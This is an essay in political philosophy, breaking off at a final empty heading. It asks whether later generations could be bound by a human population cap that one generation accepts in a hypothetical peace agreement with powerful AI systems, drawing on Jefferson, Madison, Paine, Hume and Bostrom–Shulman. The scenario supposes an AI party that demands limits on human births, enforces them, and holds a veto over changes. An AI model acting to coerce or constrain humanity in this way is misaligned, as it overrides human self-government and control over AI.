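# Whether one generation may bind later humans to a population limit agreed with AI

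## What a population limit agreed with AI would be

A population cap is a fixed upper limit on the number of humans alive at one time. Suppose living humans accepted a permanent cap as one term of a peace with powerful AI systems, and in return kept a secure share of the world's resources. They could weigh the bargain and speak for themselves, but most of the people who would live under it do not exist yet. Whether the bargain could rightfully bind those later people is a question for political philosophy and law.

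Philosophers and statesmen have argued since at least the eighteenth century over whether one generation may bind the next, mostly with constitutions and public debts in mind. Some hold that it may not. Others hold that people inherit their country's commitments along with its land and institutions, and others that an inherited limit binds only if it is fair to every generation. Nobody has agreed a population limit with AI, and AI systems cannot now conclude treaties, because international law gives that capacity to states and, within narrower bounds, to international organisations. The evidence therefore consists of argument, law and constitutional practice, applied to a hypothetical case.

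### The terms of the bargain

In this report, a coexistence agreement is the bargain itself, and the AI party is the AI system or group of systems on the other side. The signing generation is the people alive and able to take part at the time. That description fits a treaty that nearly every state ratifies after a referendum. It fits almost as well a deal that a few governments make in a hurry and everyone else reads about afterwards, though its authority would be in doubt even without considering people not yet born. Assuming that a large, well-informed majority of adults agrees helps keep the problem of later generations separate. Even then, small children alive at the signing would have no say.

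The cap applies to the number of people alive, so once the population reaches it, births can't exceed deaths. In a population of constant size N with life expectancy L, there are N/L births per year. A cap of 10 billion and a life expectancy of 73 years allow about 137 million births a year. If people came to live 150 years, the same cap would allow 67 million, and at 1,000 years only 10 million. The signers would have to choose the cap without knowing how long their descendants will live.

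The parties would also have to define who counts toward the limit. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, hold that a faithful computer emulation of a human brain would be conscious, and that a person could survive as one. If they are right, a cap on biological humans alone would leave the number of emulated people unlimited, and a cap that included emulations would need a rule for counting people who run in several copies.

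The cap could be enforced by human governments, the AI party, both together, or AI built for the purpose. Its wording would be much the same in each case, but the choice of enforcer would greatly affect what happens when a later parliament changes its mind.

Software can copy itself far faster than people can have children, so a cap on humans alone would restrict the human population while AI copies multiplied. A fairer agreement would set a matching limit on the AI party's copies. That limit is difficult to write because it is unclear whether two exact copies of a program are two individuals or one individual running twice. The drafters might limit chips or electricity instead. Humans would then have accepted a limit on their numbers in exchange for a limit on the AI party's resources, and later generations on either side could reasonably ask whether the two were ever equivalent.

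### The nearest proposals

*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) comes closest to a worked-out bargain. It argues that some digital minds, which are minds that run on computers, could become "super-beneficiaries" that turn resources into well-being far more efficiently than any human. A simple utilitarian, who wants the largest total of well-being, would then have to give such beings everything and let humanity perish once humans were no longer useful.

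To avoid both that result and the opposite one, in which humans keep everything, Shulman and Bostrom consider giving 99.99% of resources to the super-beneficiaries and 0.01% to humans. For a utilitarian, this is about 99.99% as good as giving the digital minds everything. They suggest that, from an ordinary human point of view, it may be more than 90% as good as humans owning everything, because an economy of digital minds could be many orders of magnitude richer than today's.

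The first of those percentages is arithmetic, while the second is a guess about what people want, and it is a better guess for some wants than for others. A ten-thousandth of vast resources may provide nearly all the comfort, health and safety anyone could use. But room for descendants grows in step with resources, so people who care a great deal about the future size of humanity have less reason to call the split 90% as good as the whole.

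A fixed share also makes population size matter among humans. If humanity holds a share *s* of total resources *R*, the average person among N people has *sR*/N, so doubling the population halves that amount. In the 2023 paper, Bostrom and Shulman repeat the split and list some minimum levels for humans: everybody should have access to a fantastically good life, everybody should have at least one quadrillionth of the resources in the accessible universe, and humanity as a whole should control a significant fraction, for example 10%. They warn that the case for each is weaker than for the one before. They also consider whether the dead should get a portion, but they do not say whether "everybody" includes each person born later, which is the most important question for a population cap.

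If humans are guaranteed a fixed collective share, each new human leaves less for the others but takes nothing from the AI party. The AI party then has no economic reason to ask for a population cap, though it might want one for some other reason, such as fear of a larger rival. If the guarantee is to each person, every birth adds to what the AI party owes, and a cap is the obvious way to limit that obligation. Only under a collective share, therefore, could a later generation that wanted to be more numerous and individually poorer say that its choice was nobody else's business.

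Bostrom and Shulman's figures do not imply a cap anywhere near the present population. If each person received one quadrillionth of all resources, 0.01% of the total would provide for 100 billion people, and 10% for 100 trillion. Bostrom and Shulman do not do this calculation themselves. An AI party that insisted on a limit of 10 or 11 billion would need an argument other than cosmic scarcity, perhaps one based on the limits of the Earth, where humans and machines would compete for the same land and energy long before anyone reached another star.

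Both papers discuss limits on reproduction for digital minds, not for humans. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that people could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a reactor. They say societies would surely step in, perhaps by making parents post a bond to cover each child's needs, or by issuing permits under a quota. If such rules would be acceptable for humans with that power, similar rules may be acceptable for digital minds, which really could have it. Actual humans reproduce slowly, and Shulman and Bostrom say that the restrictions they have in mind for digital minds would infringe reproductive liberty if anyone applied them to people. The 2023 paper adds that rapid copying would force regulation in the short run, while ordinary human reproduction would raise the same problem only in the very long run. This gives some support to defenders of a permanent cap, who are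 concerned with the very long run, but it falls far short of endorsing one.

A more recent proposal includes no limit on the human population. In November, the philosopher Sekatskaya (2026) proposed in *Against Coercion* a contract that would give AI systems legal personhood, including a right not to be deleted and ownership of the computing resources they need to exist. Sekatskaya leaves open how to count agents that can multiply by copying.

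One reason to make such terms permanent could be to protect each side from the other. Shulman and Bostrom think it is fairly easy to describe a future in which both sides do well, but much harder to find an arrangement that stops one side from trampling the other later. The 2023 paper gives a reason for wanting great stability. If wars, revolutions and seizures of property happened as often as they have historically, but at the speed of digital minds, a person would have to survive an implausible number of them in one lifetime. Yet the same paper warns against making too many specific permanent choices early. A coexistence agreement would combine a secure human share, which looks like the sort of protection the argument for stability recommends, with a permanent maximum human population, which looks much like the sort of choice the paper warns against.

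### When a cap would begin to constrain anyone

How much the signing generation gives up depends on where it sets the limit. As of October 2026, the latest official projection is the United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024). The UN expects the population to grow from 8.2 billion in 2024 to a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then fall to 10.2 billion by 2100. It puts the chance of a peak this century at 80%.

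Two economists, Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick, expect the population to peak sooner and at a lower level. Their model puts the peak at 9 billion in 2056, according to the Chinese news outlet 红星新闻 (Red Star News) in *新研究：2026年全球生育率或首次跌破更替水平，人口峰值将提前至2056年* (2026). Births worldwide have probably already fallen below the level that keeps a population constant in the long run. They write that this "has never happened before in our history as a species" (quoted in Pethokoukis, 2026, *Is progress possible in an empty world?*).

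Under either projection, a cap of 11 billion would not limit any growth the signers expected. A cap of 9 billion would stop growth decades before the UN's projected peak but barely lower the peak that Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick foresee. A cap of 8 billion would be below the number of people already alive. The signers could thus choose a cap that required great sacrifice from them or none, and the latter would presumably be much easier to get through a referendum.

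Any burden from the limit may come very late, if it comes at all. Most projections stop at 2100, but the demographer Samir KC has extended four widely used scenarios to 2300, as described in *What will society look like after the world's population hits its peak?* (2026), published by the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis. In the central scenario, the population falls to about 4.2 billion by 2300. Two others end near 1 billion. Only the high-fertility scenario, which ends above 15 billion, would have exceeded a cap of 11 billion by then. Most of the spread comes from small differences in family size sustained over two centuries, and nobody can claim to know what those differences will be.

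A low population may not stay low, either. *Long-term population projections* (2024) goes beyond the usual range of scenarios to include some in which fertility recovers and increases. If the population were 4.2 billion in 2300 and grew by half a percent a year, it would reach the cap of 11 billion in roughly 190 years. The cap would then first restrict couples around 2490, after more than four centuries in which it had restricted no one.

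These projections may well understate the burden on the signers, because they all assume that people will keep dying at about the ages they do now. Bostrom and Shulman count extreme longevity among the benefits that advanced AI could bring. The UN estimates that about 134 million babies were born in 2024. In the extreme case where births stayed at that level and deaths fell almost to nothing, the population would climb from 8.2 to 11 billion in about 21 years. A peace that brought very long lives could therefore make a seemingly harmless cap burdensome within the signers' own lifetimes. The young would feel it first, because older people would already fill the places it allowed.

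### What it means for the cap to bind

If a woman born in 2470 wants a child when the population is at the cap, saying that the old agreement binds her might mean three different things.

The first is **legal validity**, meaning that the cap belongs to the law in force where she lives and a court would apply it. The second is **moral obligation**, meaning that she would do wrong by breaking the cap, or her generation would do wrong by repudiating it. The third is **constraint in fact**, meaning that she cannot exceed the cap, or can do so only with terrible consequences, regardless of the law or what she owes. A locked door constrains people without obliging them to stay in the room. A state that withdraws from a treaty by the proper procedure is legally free of it but may still owe something to a partner who relied on its word. So a defender of the cap who points out that the AI party would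 enforce it anyway has addressed only constraint in fact.

Most of the dispute over later generations concerns legitimacy. Philosophers call a rule legitimate when those who made or uphold it have a right to do so, which gives the people under it a reason to comply beyond fear of punishment. Social scientists often use the word to mean only that people believe such a right exists. Four centuries of schooling could probably produce that belief without settling whether it was true.

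Consent is the most familiar source of legitimacy, and some forms of it are stronger than others. People may consent expressly, by a vote or a signature, or tacitly, for instance by staying in a country and accepting what it provides. Philosophers also appeal to hypothetical consent, meaning what people would agree to under fair conditions, though they dispute whether that is consent at all. The woman born in 2470 gave no express consent to the cap, but hardly anyone now alive gave express consent to the constitution they live under. If her complaint rested only on the lack of express consent, she would have to reject nearly all inherited law too. She also needs to argue that a rule on births carries special weight, or that the cap is different because she cannot change it.

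It also matters whether a person bound by the cap was ever alive at the same time as the signers. Generations overlap when some of their members are alive at the same time. Someone who votes for the cap at 20 and dies at 100 overlaps with everybody born in the eighty years between, and those people can argue with the signers, outvote them and refuse to look after them. When generations don't overlap, the later one can't reward or punish the earlier, and the earlier can leave burdens to people it will never face. A cap set just below the expected population peak would constrain the signers' own children and grandchildren, while one set well above the peak would, if it ever constrained anyone, most likely constrain people who never overlapped with the signers.

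The remaining term, entrenchment, means making a rule harder to change than ordinary law, or impossible to change. Constitutions do this by requiring large majorities or long delays, and a few forbid any amendment to certain clauses. A coexistence agreement might also require the AI party's consent to any change, so that even a unanimous human vote would not be enough. Entrenchment is a legal matter and differs from lock-in, which means that a rule can no longer be changed in practice, for a very long time or for good. People could be locked in to a population cap that was not entrenched if human parliaments kept the legal power to repeal it by a simple majority but machines went on enforcing it regardless.

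## The view that no generation may bind the next

On this view, the generation that signs the agreement may limit only its own numbers, and only while it lives. The view holds that rules made by people now dead have no rightful authority over the living, which lawyers call the dead-hand objection. Each generation can claim generational sovereignty, a right to live under rules it chooses. Thomas Jefferson made the classic version of this argument in a letter of 6 September 1789, *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*. He was thinking mostly about public debt, which a population cap resembles quite closely.

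### Jefferson's argument

Jefferson starts from a premise he takes to be self-evident, that the earth belongs "in usufruct to the living". Usufruct is the legal right to use a thing and take its produce without using it up. A tenant for life, for example, may pick the apples but not fell the orchard. Jefferson adds that the dead have neither powers nor rights over the earth.

He applies this first to one person. When a landholder dies, his land goes back to society. His child or creditor may get it, but only because their society has made a law that allows it. Nobody inherits by natural right, so the landholder has no natural right to make the next holder pay his debts. If he had such a right, he could consume several generations' worth of produce in his lifetime, and the land would in effect belong to the dead.

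Jefferson then extends the argument from one person to a whole society. He holds that a society's rights can be no more than the sum of its members' rights, so if no individual can burden his successors, all of them acting together can't either. Anyone who thinks a people has rights and duties that its members lack individually will reject this step. Jefferson thinks the case for a whole generation is, if anything, stronger, because society can hand a dead man's land to his creditor, but no higher authority remains to hand a dead generation's territory to anyone.

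One of Jefferson's examples fits the cap well. Suppose the French of Louis XV's day had borrowed from bankers in Genoa, on condition that the bankers ask for no interest for 19 years and then receive 12⅝ per cent a year for ever. (That is roughly the yearly interest on a 5 per cent loan once 19 years of unpaid interest have been added to it.) The borrowers spend the money on their own pleasure, and most of them are dead when the interest comes due. Jefferson thinks their successors owe nothing. A cap set above the expected population peak is similar, because the signers get peace at once and people born much later bear the restriction.

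The Genoese loan differs in that the money was gone before repayment was due, whereas people in 2470 might still be enjoying the peace and the secure share of resources. Jefferson would answer that each generation gets its right to the soil from nature, not from its predecessors, so nobody can demand anything in return for what was already its own. That answer works better for the resources than for the peace, because nature does not supply peace.

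Jefferson describes people who paid for perpetual privileges as good-faith purchasers of something the seller had no right to convey. On this view, the AI party would be in the same position, because the people who agreed to restrict births in the twenty-fifth century had no right to do so. Later humans might keep to the cap out of generosity or prudence, but the AI party could not demand it as a right. Jefferson wanted France to announce this principle in its constitution to warn lenders. An AI party given the same warning would presumably offer less in return for a promise that expires, or insist on some means of enforcement instead. The view therefore disadvantages the living too, since they cannot secure as much peace with a temporary promise as with a permanent one.

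### The nineteen-year limit

To find out when a generation's authority ends, Jefferson first imagines one whose members are all born on the same day, come of age at 21, and die together 34 years later. They may bind themselves and their lands for 34 years at age 21, for 33 years at 22, and for only one year at 54.

Real societies lose and gain members daily, so Jefferson turns to a mortality table by the French naturalist Buffon, which gives the ages at which 23,994 people died. He imagines a society in which 23,994 people are born every year and die at those ages. Its population stays constant at 617,703, of whom 348,417 are over 21. Half of those adults will be dead in 18 years and 8 months, which he rounds to 19 years. By then, most of the adults who made a decision are dead, and he thinks it no longer binds the living. He applies the limit first to debts and then to constitutions and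 laws. Every constitution and law "naturally expires at the end of 19 years", and enforcing it longer is "an act of force, and not of right".

On Jefferson's argument, the cap lapses unless the living adopt it again, which they may do as often as they like. But a cap that first restricted couples around 2490, as in the earlier example of a recovering population, would have needed more than twenty renewals by then, all but the last few from people it would never restrict.

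Jefferson's figure of 19 years depends on how long people live. In a constant population where everyone died at exactly age *L*, half of those over 21 would be dead after (*L* − 21)/2 years. That is 26 years if people live to 73, about 65 if they live to 150, and about 490 if they live to 1,000. If peace with AI brought very long lives, Jefferson's rule would let a cap run for centuries without a vote. The rule protects the living from decisions made by the dead, but it gives young people much less protection from decisions made by older people who are still alive.

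One objection to this view is that later people could repeal the cap if they disliked it. Jefferson foresaw this objection, and Madison pressed a version of it, arguing that people who leave a law standing tacitly accept it. Jefferson replied first that anyone who offers a power of repeal as an equivalent to expiry has already admitted the right to be free of the old law. Second, he argued that the two are not equivalent in practice, because the people cannot assemble themselves, their representation is unequal, factions capture public councils, and bribery and private interest corrupt them. Repeal requires a law's opponents to win a vote despite every obstacle in the legislature, whereas expiry requires its supporters to win a vote to keep it.

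Jefferson complained that the power of repeal works badly. If the coexistence agreement required the AI party's consent to any change, later humans would not have even a flawed power to repeal it on their own.

### Paine's claim about property in posterity

Thomas Paine, the English-born pamphleteer of the American and French revolutions, went further than Jefferson. He objected to the Parliament of 1688, which had submitted the English people and their descendants to William and Mary and their heirs for ever. In *Rights of Man*, Paine (1791) argued that no parliament or generation ever had the power to do that, and that clauses attempting it are null and void. He wrote that man has no property in man, "neither has any generation a property in the generations ...". A perpetual population cap would be valid for 19 years on Jefferson's account, even for people who came of age in that time,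 whereas on Paine's the part that concerned posterity would be void from the first day.

Paine worked out the details in *Dissertation on the First Principles of Government* (1795). He begins with children alive when a law is made, arguing that adults hold minors' rights in trust and may not give them away. If a girl of 15 had been born a few years sooner, everyone would grant her right to speak and vote against the law. If the law still prevents her from exercising that right when she is grown, it has taken the right from her. This argument applies directly to a low population cap, which would restrict the signers' own children.

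Paine thinks that no part of the "ever-running flood of generations" has authority over any other, so the living have none over people not yet born. In his view, a generation that legislates for the time after its death is bequeathing something it never owned. He also notes that a generation that installs a hereditary monarchy lives under a king it chose, and only its successors get a king by inheritance. Signers who set the cap above any population they expect to see do something similar, since they leave their successors a limit they don't expect to face themselves.

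Paine's writings only partly support the case against the cap, however. In 1786 he defended the Bank of North America after the Pennsylvania assembly repealed its charter. He argued that a later assembly may repeal a law but may not unilaterally cancel a contract the state has made with outside parties. A coexistence agreement is clearly such a contract. In the same pamphlet he proposed that acts of the legislature should last no more than thirty years, so his early position would probably bind a new parliament to the agreement only for a limited term. By 1805 he accepted that some measures, such as sales of public land, have to be permanent, and he wanted two successive legislatures to pass them, with an election in between.

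Treating the cap as a measure like the sale of public land seems a stretch. People who sell public land give up something they hold, but people who sign a permanent cap decide what others may do with their own lives, which is much closer to what Parliament did in 1688.

### Consent, one person at a time

Philosophers now tend to state the problem in terms of consent. The citizens who negotiate and approve a constitution are necessarily contemporaries, and the political philosopher Víctor Muñiz-Fraticelli, in a passage quoted in Futility Closet's *Sunrise, Sunset*, asks what binding force it keeps for people who took no part. He calls a constitution perpetual if it has no expiry date and its makers intend it to govern a society for as long as that society exists, even if they allow for amendment. Tremmel (2019), in *Whose constitution?*, objects that this definition fails to distinguish a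 constitution nobody can ever change from one that a majority could amend tomorrow. A population cap that parliaments could lift by an ordinary vote and one that nobody could lift would both count as perpetual, but only the second would leave the woman born in 2470 without a remedy.

The most developed modern answer comes from Michael Otsuka, a philosopher who combines strong rights over one's own body with equal claims to the earth's resources. In *How to be a Libertarian without being Inegalitarian*, Otsuka (2006) argues that political authority comes only from the free, rational and informed consent of each person governed. John Locke thought that people consent tacitly by staying in a country. David Hume replied that this is like saying a man consents to a captain's rule by staying aboard a ship, even though he was carried on asleep and can leave only by jumping into the sea.

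Otsuka tries to repair Locke's theory by specifying conditions under which staying in a society would express real agreement. Everyone would need to have a fair share of resources, be able to choose among many different kinds of society, be able to afford to move, and even be able to live alone on a plot of land as a one-person state. He accepts that people could legitimately consent to very strict regimes under those conditions. A religious community that limited births among people who had freely chosen to live there might pass his test.

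A cap on the whole species would apply in every society a person might move to, and even to someone living alone on their own plot, so nobody's choice of where to live could show that they accepted it. On Otsuka's theory, the cap therefore has authority only over the people who freely agreed to it. Renewing it by majority vote would not give it authority over those who were outvoted.

Otsuka allows that a catastrophe could override the right not to be governed without consent. If exceeding the cap would start a war with the AI party, governments might be justified in enforcing the limit on people who never agreed to it. But the emergency would not give them the authority that consent confers, and their justification would last only as long as the danger.

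### Generations do not arrive in blocks

The arguments so far rely on talk of "generations", which have no clear boundaries outside Jefferson's thought experiment. If one woman turns 21 the day before the agreement is signed and another the day after, it is hard to take seriously the claim that the first belongs to the sovereign generation and the second is its subject. Tremmel points out that "generation" can mean either an age group or everyone alive at a given time. In the second sense, the present generation changes one person at a time, so there is no moment when a new sovereign generation takes over and the old laws expire.

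Jefferson holds that a generation's authority ends when half of its original adults have died. Paine ends it when the new adults outnumber the survivors, which he estimates takes 14 to 21 years. The two tests agree if the population is constant. Paine's date comes sooner than Jefferson's in a growing population and later in a shrinking one, which matters because most projections show a long decline. Either date is a reasonable convention, but it is hard to see how a natural right could begin when one death turns a majority into a minority.

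Kwan (2025), in *Ecological Sustainability*, thinks generations cannot hold sovereignty because the line between them is arbitrary, yet it determines whether a decision counts as a generation's own. Generations such as millennials also share experiences and stereotypes, but they have no parliament or other institution for making decisions, and they don't think of themselves as political communities.

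The overlap between generations considerably weakens the case against the cap in the first decades, because signers and newcomers are living and voting side by side and nobody can say whose rule it is. It weakens the case less later on, because if people live about as long as they do now, every signer will be dead by 2490 wherever one draws the line. Jefferson's picture of one block replacing another is close enough to the truth for generations that never overlap.

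A different worry is that no generation can leave its successors fully self-determining, because its decisions will always affect them, as the political scientist Michael Rose argues in *Constitutions as Intergenerational Contracts* (Intergenerational Justice Review, 2016). A generation that refused the cap would still leave its successors the consequences, which might include a war. That is true, and it is a reason to hesitate before calling refusal neutral. But leaving people a bad situation is different from claiming their obedience. Someone born after a lost war has to live with the ruins but has no duty to preserve them.

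### Whether renewal would supply the missing consent

A population cap that lapses every 19 years, as under Jefferson's scheme, is supposed to gain new authority from each renewal vote. In *Could Present Laws Legitimately Bind Future Generations?*, Agmon (2016) argues that the scheme fails by its own standard because it leaves two large groups under laws they never accepted.

The first group is people who come of age between votes. They may wait almost 19 years for a say, and Agmon calls them the lost generation. In the constant population that Jefferson describes, they make up half of all adults by the last day of the term. Tremmel thinks the objection is overstated, because without renewal every later generation would be lost, and people who just miss an ordinary election also have to wait. This is a fair reason to prefer renewal to perpetuity, but it does not show that the people waiting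 have consented.

Agmon considers holding the vote more often, say every four years. People would not wait long for a vote, but each one would reopen the basic terms of political life. Muñiz-Fraticelli fears that even a 19-year cycle would bring instability and make long projects impossible. Otsuka disagrees, noting that Britain and Israel let a simple parliamentary majority change their basic laws and seldom see upheaval. Whoever is right about constitutions, humans and AI would find it hard to rely on a peace that came up for renewal every four years.

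The second group consists of people who never agreed to let a majority decide for them. If authority requires each person's consent, a vote binds only those who have accepted the voting procedure, and taking part does not prove acceptance. Agmon imagines Mohanad, a Palestinian who became an Israeli citizen after Jewish forces took his city in 1948. He votes to protect his interests, without thereby accepting the state's authority. Similarly, in a referendum on renewing the cap, a voter who thought any cap illegitimate might well vote for 11 billion to prevent a cap of 9 billion.

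Agmon's comparison of two states, each with 100 people, helps show whether renewal could at least make the cap more legitimate. In one state nobody has consented to the government, and in the other 50 people have. On a strict view of the right not to be ruled without consent, both are illegitimate. If we count violations of that right instead, the second state does better, but a place with no government would do better still. Agmon concludes that anyone who wants legitimacy through consent should look for an alternative to Jefferson's scheme.

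This view is hard to accept for constitutions, because the alternative to them seems to be anarchy. A population cap is easier to give up, since humanity has never had one and being without it would be nothing new, unless the AI party responded with force. But consent theorists still have a problem, because their principle also rules out nearly all other inherited law. Bertram (2004), in *If the past is another country, how about a declaration of independence?*, suspects that many readers will take such results to refute the idea that authority rests on consent.

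One democratic argument against a permanent cap relies on majority rule, not on everyone's consent. Agmon rejects this as a reading of Jefferson, because a state that is already democratic would not need to re-enact its laws. That seems right about automatic expiry, but it does not answer the demand that a present majority be able to change the rules. Entrenchment limits that freedom, as Gosseries (2008) observes in *Constitutions and Future Generations*. Someone who makes this argument could accept a cap that stayed in force for centuries without a vote, provided that people could lift it when they wanted to.

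Kwan reaches a similar conclusion without giving generations any rights. In Kwan's view, the right to self-determination belongs to a people, a political community that lasts while its members come and go. A people cannot permanently waive that right while it continues to exist, because the waiver would deny future members a say. It may set up a monarchy, for example, but it must keep a constitutional way to withdraw the monarch's authority later. Because the argument concerns a group that already exists, it does not depend on where one generation stops and the next begins.

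Kwan also allows that a people may control its own numbers through domestic policy, perhaps to protect its environment. Adopting a cap may therefore be an exercise of self-determination. It conflicts with self-determination when a people makes the cap permanent or gives the AI party a veto over changing it. Defenders of the agreement could reasonably reply that Kwan discusses waiving the whole right, while the agreement gives up control over only one subject. But the reason for forbidding the waiver is that later members lose their say, and a permanent cap or an AI veto would also take away their say over population.

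In Kwan's view, the one exception is that a people may dissolve itself, since it will then have no future members to exclude. This hardly helps signers who hope that their descendants will live in peace beside AI.

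## The view that later generations inherit a people's commitments

If a people lasts while its members come and go, as Kwan holds, it can have debts as well as rights. Defenders of a permanent cap could then tell the woman born in 2470 that her own people made the agreement, and that she has inherited its promises along with the peace and resources they secured.

Modern states already act on something like this view. Leshem (2018) observes in *The state as a moral person and the problem of transgenerational binding* that they assume one generation can bind later ones through laws and contracts, such as constitutions and sovereign debt. The fact that states do this does not justify it, and lenders have obvious reasons to favor the practice. James Madison made an early and careful attempt to justify it in his reply to Jefferson's letter on 4 February 1790.

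### Madison's account between the dead and the living

In *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, Madison sorts the acts of a society into three classes: its constitution, laws with stipulations the legislature cannot revoke at will, and all other laws. His objections to letting constitutions and ordinary laws expire are mainly practical. For the second class, he thinks Jefferson's principle needs exceptions in theory too. A coexistence agreement would belong to this class because it includes a promise to an outside party.

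Madison argues that even if the earth is nature's gift to the living, the gift covers only the earth in its natural state. The dead improved it, and the living who benefit from those improvements owe something in return. They can meet this obligation only by carrying out the wishes that the dead attached to the improvements. A peace with the AI party would count as such an improvement, because people had to negotiate it.

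Showing that people owe something falls well short of showing that they must carry out the wishes of the dead. People who inherit a bridge may have to keep it in repair, but few would think they must also close it on Sundays because the builders were devout. The cap is a better case than the Sunday rule if it was a condition of the peace rather than a wish the signers added. But then the woman born in 2470 would owe her compliance to the AI party, in return for a peace it was still keeping, and the argument would no longer depend on the wishes of the dead.

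Madison's idea still has followers. In *The Earth Belongs to the Living*, a Federalist Society video on his debate with Jefferson, the law professor Ilan Wurman presents the US Constitution itself as an improvement that puts the living in debt. Wurman goes further than Madison, whose letter makes the argument only for irrevocable stipulations.

Madison next argues that some debts benefit the unborn at least as much as the borrowers. His examples are the cost of repelling a conquest, whose evils would descend through many generations, and the debt of the United States, which he thought far larger than any burden his own generation had reason to fear for itself. Unlike the Genoese loan in Jefferson's example, a war loan may pay for something that the borrowers' grandchildren still enjoy, such as their independence. A cap accepted to avoid a ruinous war looks much more like the war loan.

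A nation can pay off a war loan, however. Madison complains that 19 years may be too short to pay off such debts, which is an argument for a longer term. Nobody could pay off a permanent cap. The people of 2490 would owe exactly what the people of 2090 had owed, and their compliance would not reduce what the people of 2890 owed. Defenders could answer that the AI party keeps the peace every day, so the cap is more like rent than debt. That seems a fair description, but tenants can usually end their lease, while later generations could not end a permanent cap.

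### Whether a cap would pass Madison's test

Madison's test for inherited burdens is that they must not exceed the benefits the dead gave the living. This test is hard to apply to a population cap, because the burdens and the benefits may fall centuries apart.

In the earlier example, a cap of 11 billion first restricts couples around 2490, so until then people get the benefits of the agreement without being restricted by it. If the population would otherwise have kept growing by half a percent a year, the cap would then start to prevent about 55 million births annually. A defender could weigh that burden against the benefits of all the centuries since the signing. But Madison's account is between the dead and the living, so the earlier peace seems to count only to the extent that the people of 2490 inherit its results, such as wealth, knowledge and undamaged cities.

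How much the agreement benefited later generations also depends on what would have happened without it. The benefit was enormous if the alternative was a war that left the planet in ruins, and very small if the AI party would have kept the peace anyway. Or suppose the AI party would have settled for a limit of 20 billion, but the human negotiators accepted 11 billion because none of them expected to live to see either number reached. Later generations would still benefit from the peace, but the lower limit would restrict them for no benefit. A proper assessment would therefore compare the cap with the mildest terms that could have secured the same peace. The signers might have a rough idea of those terms, but people four centuries later would probably have to guess.

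Madison thought that few of the burdens nations had passed down would survive such an audit. Although he criticized Jefferson's principle, he ended his letter by praising it as "a salutary curb on the living generation" and said he would like to see American legislators adopt it in that spirit. He wanted them to think hard before leaving burdens to their successors.

The same agreement could pass the test in 2100, when the danger of war was great and the population was far below the limit, and fail it in 2490, when the danger had gone and the limit had begun to cause hardship. Madison's reason for letting obligations descend was equity, and a generation that lost more than it gained from the agreement would have no reason in equity to keep it. His argument can support a cap that lasts a very long time, but it does not justify the signers in putting the cap beyond review.

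### Expiring laws and tacit assent

The rest of Madison's letter concerns what would happen if laws expired. Unless legislators re-enacted them in time, most property rights would lapse, and people who wanted the old distribution back would fight people who wanted a new one. Property would lose value as the expiry date approached, and steady work would seem less worthwhile. Jefferson had argued that obstacles in the legislature made repeal an inadequate remedy, and Madison added that the same obstacles would make re-enactment a poor protection against anarchy.

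Madison's worry is, if anything, more serious for a peace treaty. If the peace ended on a known date unless every major parliament voted to renew it, both sides would spend the preceding years preparing for the vote to fail. This is a good reason to let the agreement continue by default, but it doesn't justify stopping later people from ending it, because a law that stays in force until someone repeals it never leaves the gap he feared.

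Madison thought only the doctrine of tacit assent could resolve these difficulties, and he inferred assent wherever nobody positively dissented. He added that Jefferson needed the doctrine too. In Madison's view, a majority has no natural right to bind a minority. The right comes from a compact made for convenience, which in strict theory every member has to accept. Unless newcomers can accept it tacitly, a society would have to re-enact all its laws unanimously whenever somebody came of age, or get each newcomer's express agreement to majority rule. Agmon uses the lack of such express agreement to reject Jefferson's renewal votes, while Madison uses it to defend inherited law.

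Tacit assent can support a cap only if silence amounts to agreement. Locke (1689), in *Second Treatise of Government*, thinks it sometimes does. He denies that a father can bind his children by any compact, since a grown son is as free as his father was. But a father may attach conditions to his land, which a son must accept if he wants it. Anyone who owns property in a country, lodges there for a week or merely travels on its roads also tacitly consents to obey its laws. This obligation lasts only while he holds the property or remains in the country. An owner may give up his property and join another commonwealth, or help to found one in some empty place.

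On Locke's theory, the signers could not promise that people in the twenty-fifth century would limit their births. They could attach the limit to the secure share of resources, so that people who drew on the share accepted the cap and people who declined it were free. A worldwide cap is a different agreement, because it also counts people who take nothing from the share and leaves them no empty place to start again. To satisfy Locke, the signers would have to exempt anyone who renounced the share and settled elsewhere, perhaps in another planetary system. An AI party that wanted the cap because it feared a large rival would be unlikely to agree to this exemption.

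In *Of the Original Contract*, Hume gives an example that is a stronger objection to Madison than his better-known one of the passenger carried aboard a ship asleep. He imagines a usurper whose troops are so disciplined that for ten or a dozen years nobody rebels or even murmurs. Hume thinks it absurd to say that people who detest the usurper have consented to his rule. By Madison's criterion they have, since they showed no positive dissent. Hume argues that people can consent tacitly only where they think the matter depends on their choice.

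People seldom protest against a limit they are nowhere near, so if the cap were high, four centuries without complaint would be almost no evidence that anyone accepted it. The first real evidence would come when couples wanted children that the cap did not allow.

Hume thought inherited law had some authority. If one human generation died as the next arrived, as with silkworms and butterflies, he thought each might choose its own government. But because people are born and die every hour, newcomers had to keep fairly close to the established constitution for government to be stable. In his view, people must obey governments because society could not survive otherwise, and they must keep promises for the same sort of reason, so nothing is gained by deriving one duty from the other.

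Hume would therefore give the woman born in 2470 a reason to respect the cap if breaking it would cause a war. This may be the best reason her government could offer. But it would apply just as well to a cap that nobody had agreed to, so her ancestors' signature would not strengthen that reason.

Defenders of this view could set consent aside and argue that someone born after the agreement should bear her share of the burden because she benefits from the peace. But although she could turn down an allotment of resources, she cannot refuse peace, which covers everyone. Receiving it therefore does not mean that she has agreed to bear the burden.

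Madison can answer this, because his arguments about improvements and war debts appeal to equity, and people can owe things in equity that they never agreed to. In many legal systems, a doctor who treats an unconscious stranger may claim a fee, but the fee must be reasonable, and the doctor does not have the final say on what is reasonable. If the peace creates a debt of this kind, its size depends on what the peace is worth to the people who receive it, not on the figure the signers wrote down.

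It is also unclear how anyone could repay the dead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* notes that generations that never overlap cannot cooperate or exchange anything. Some philosophers, however, defend forms of indirect reciprocity in which the original giver need not benefit. On that approach, people could repay their predecessors by leaving their successors a peace at least as good. They would then have a duty to maintain the peace, but a duty to keep the cap only as long as the peace depended on it.

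### A people that lasts

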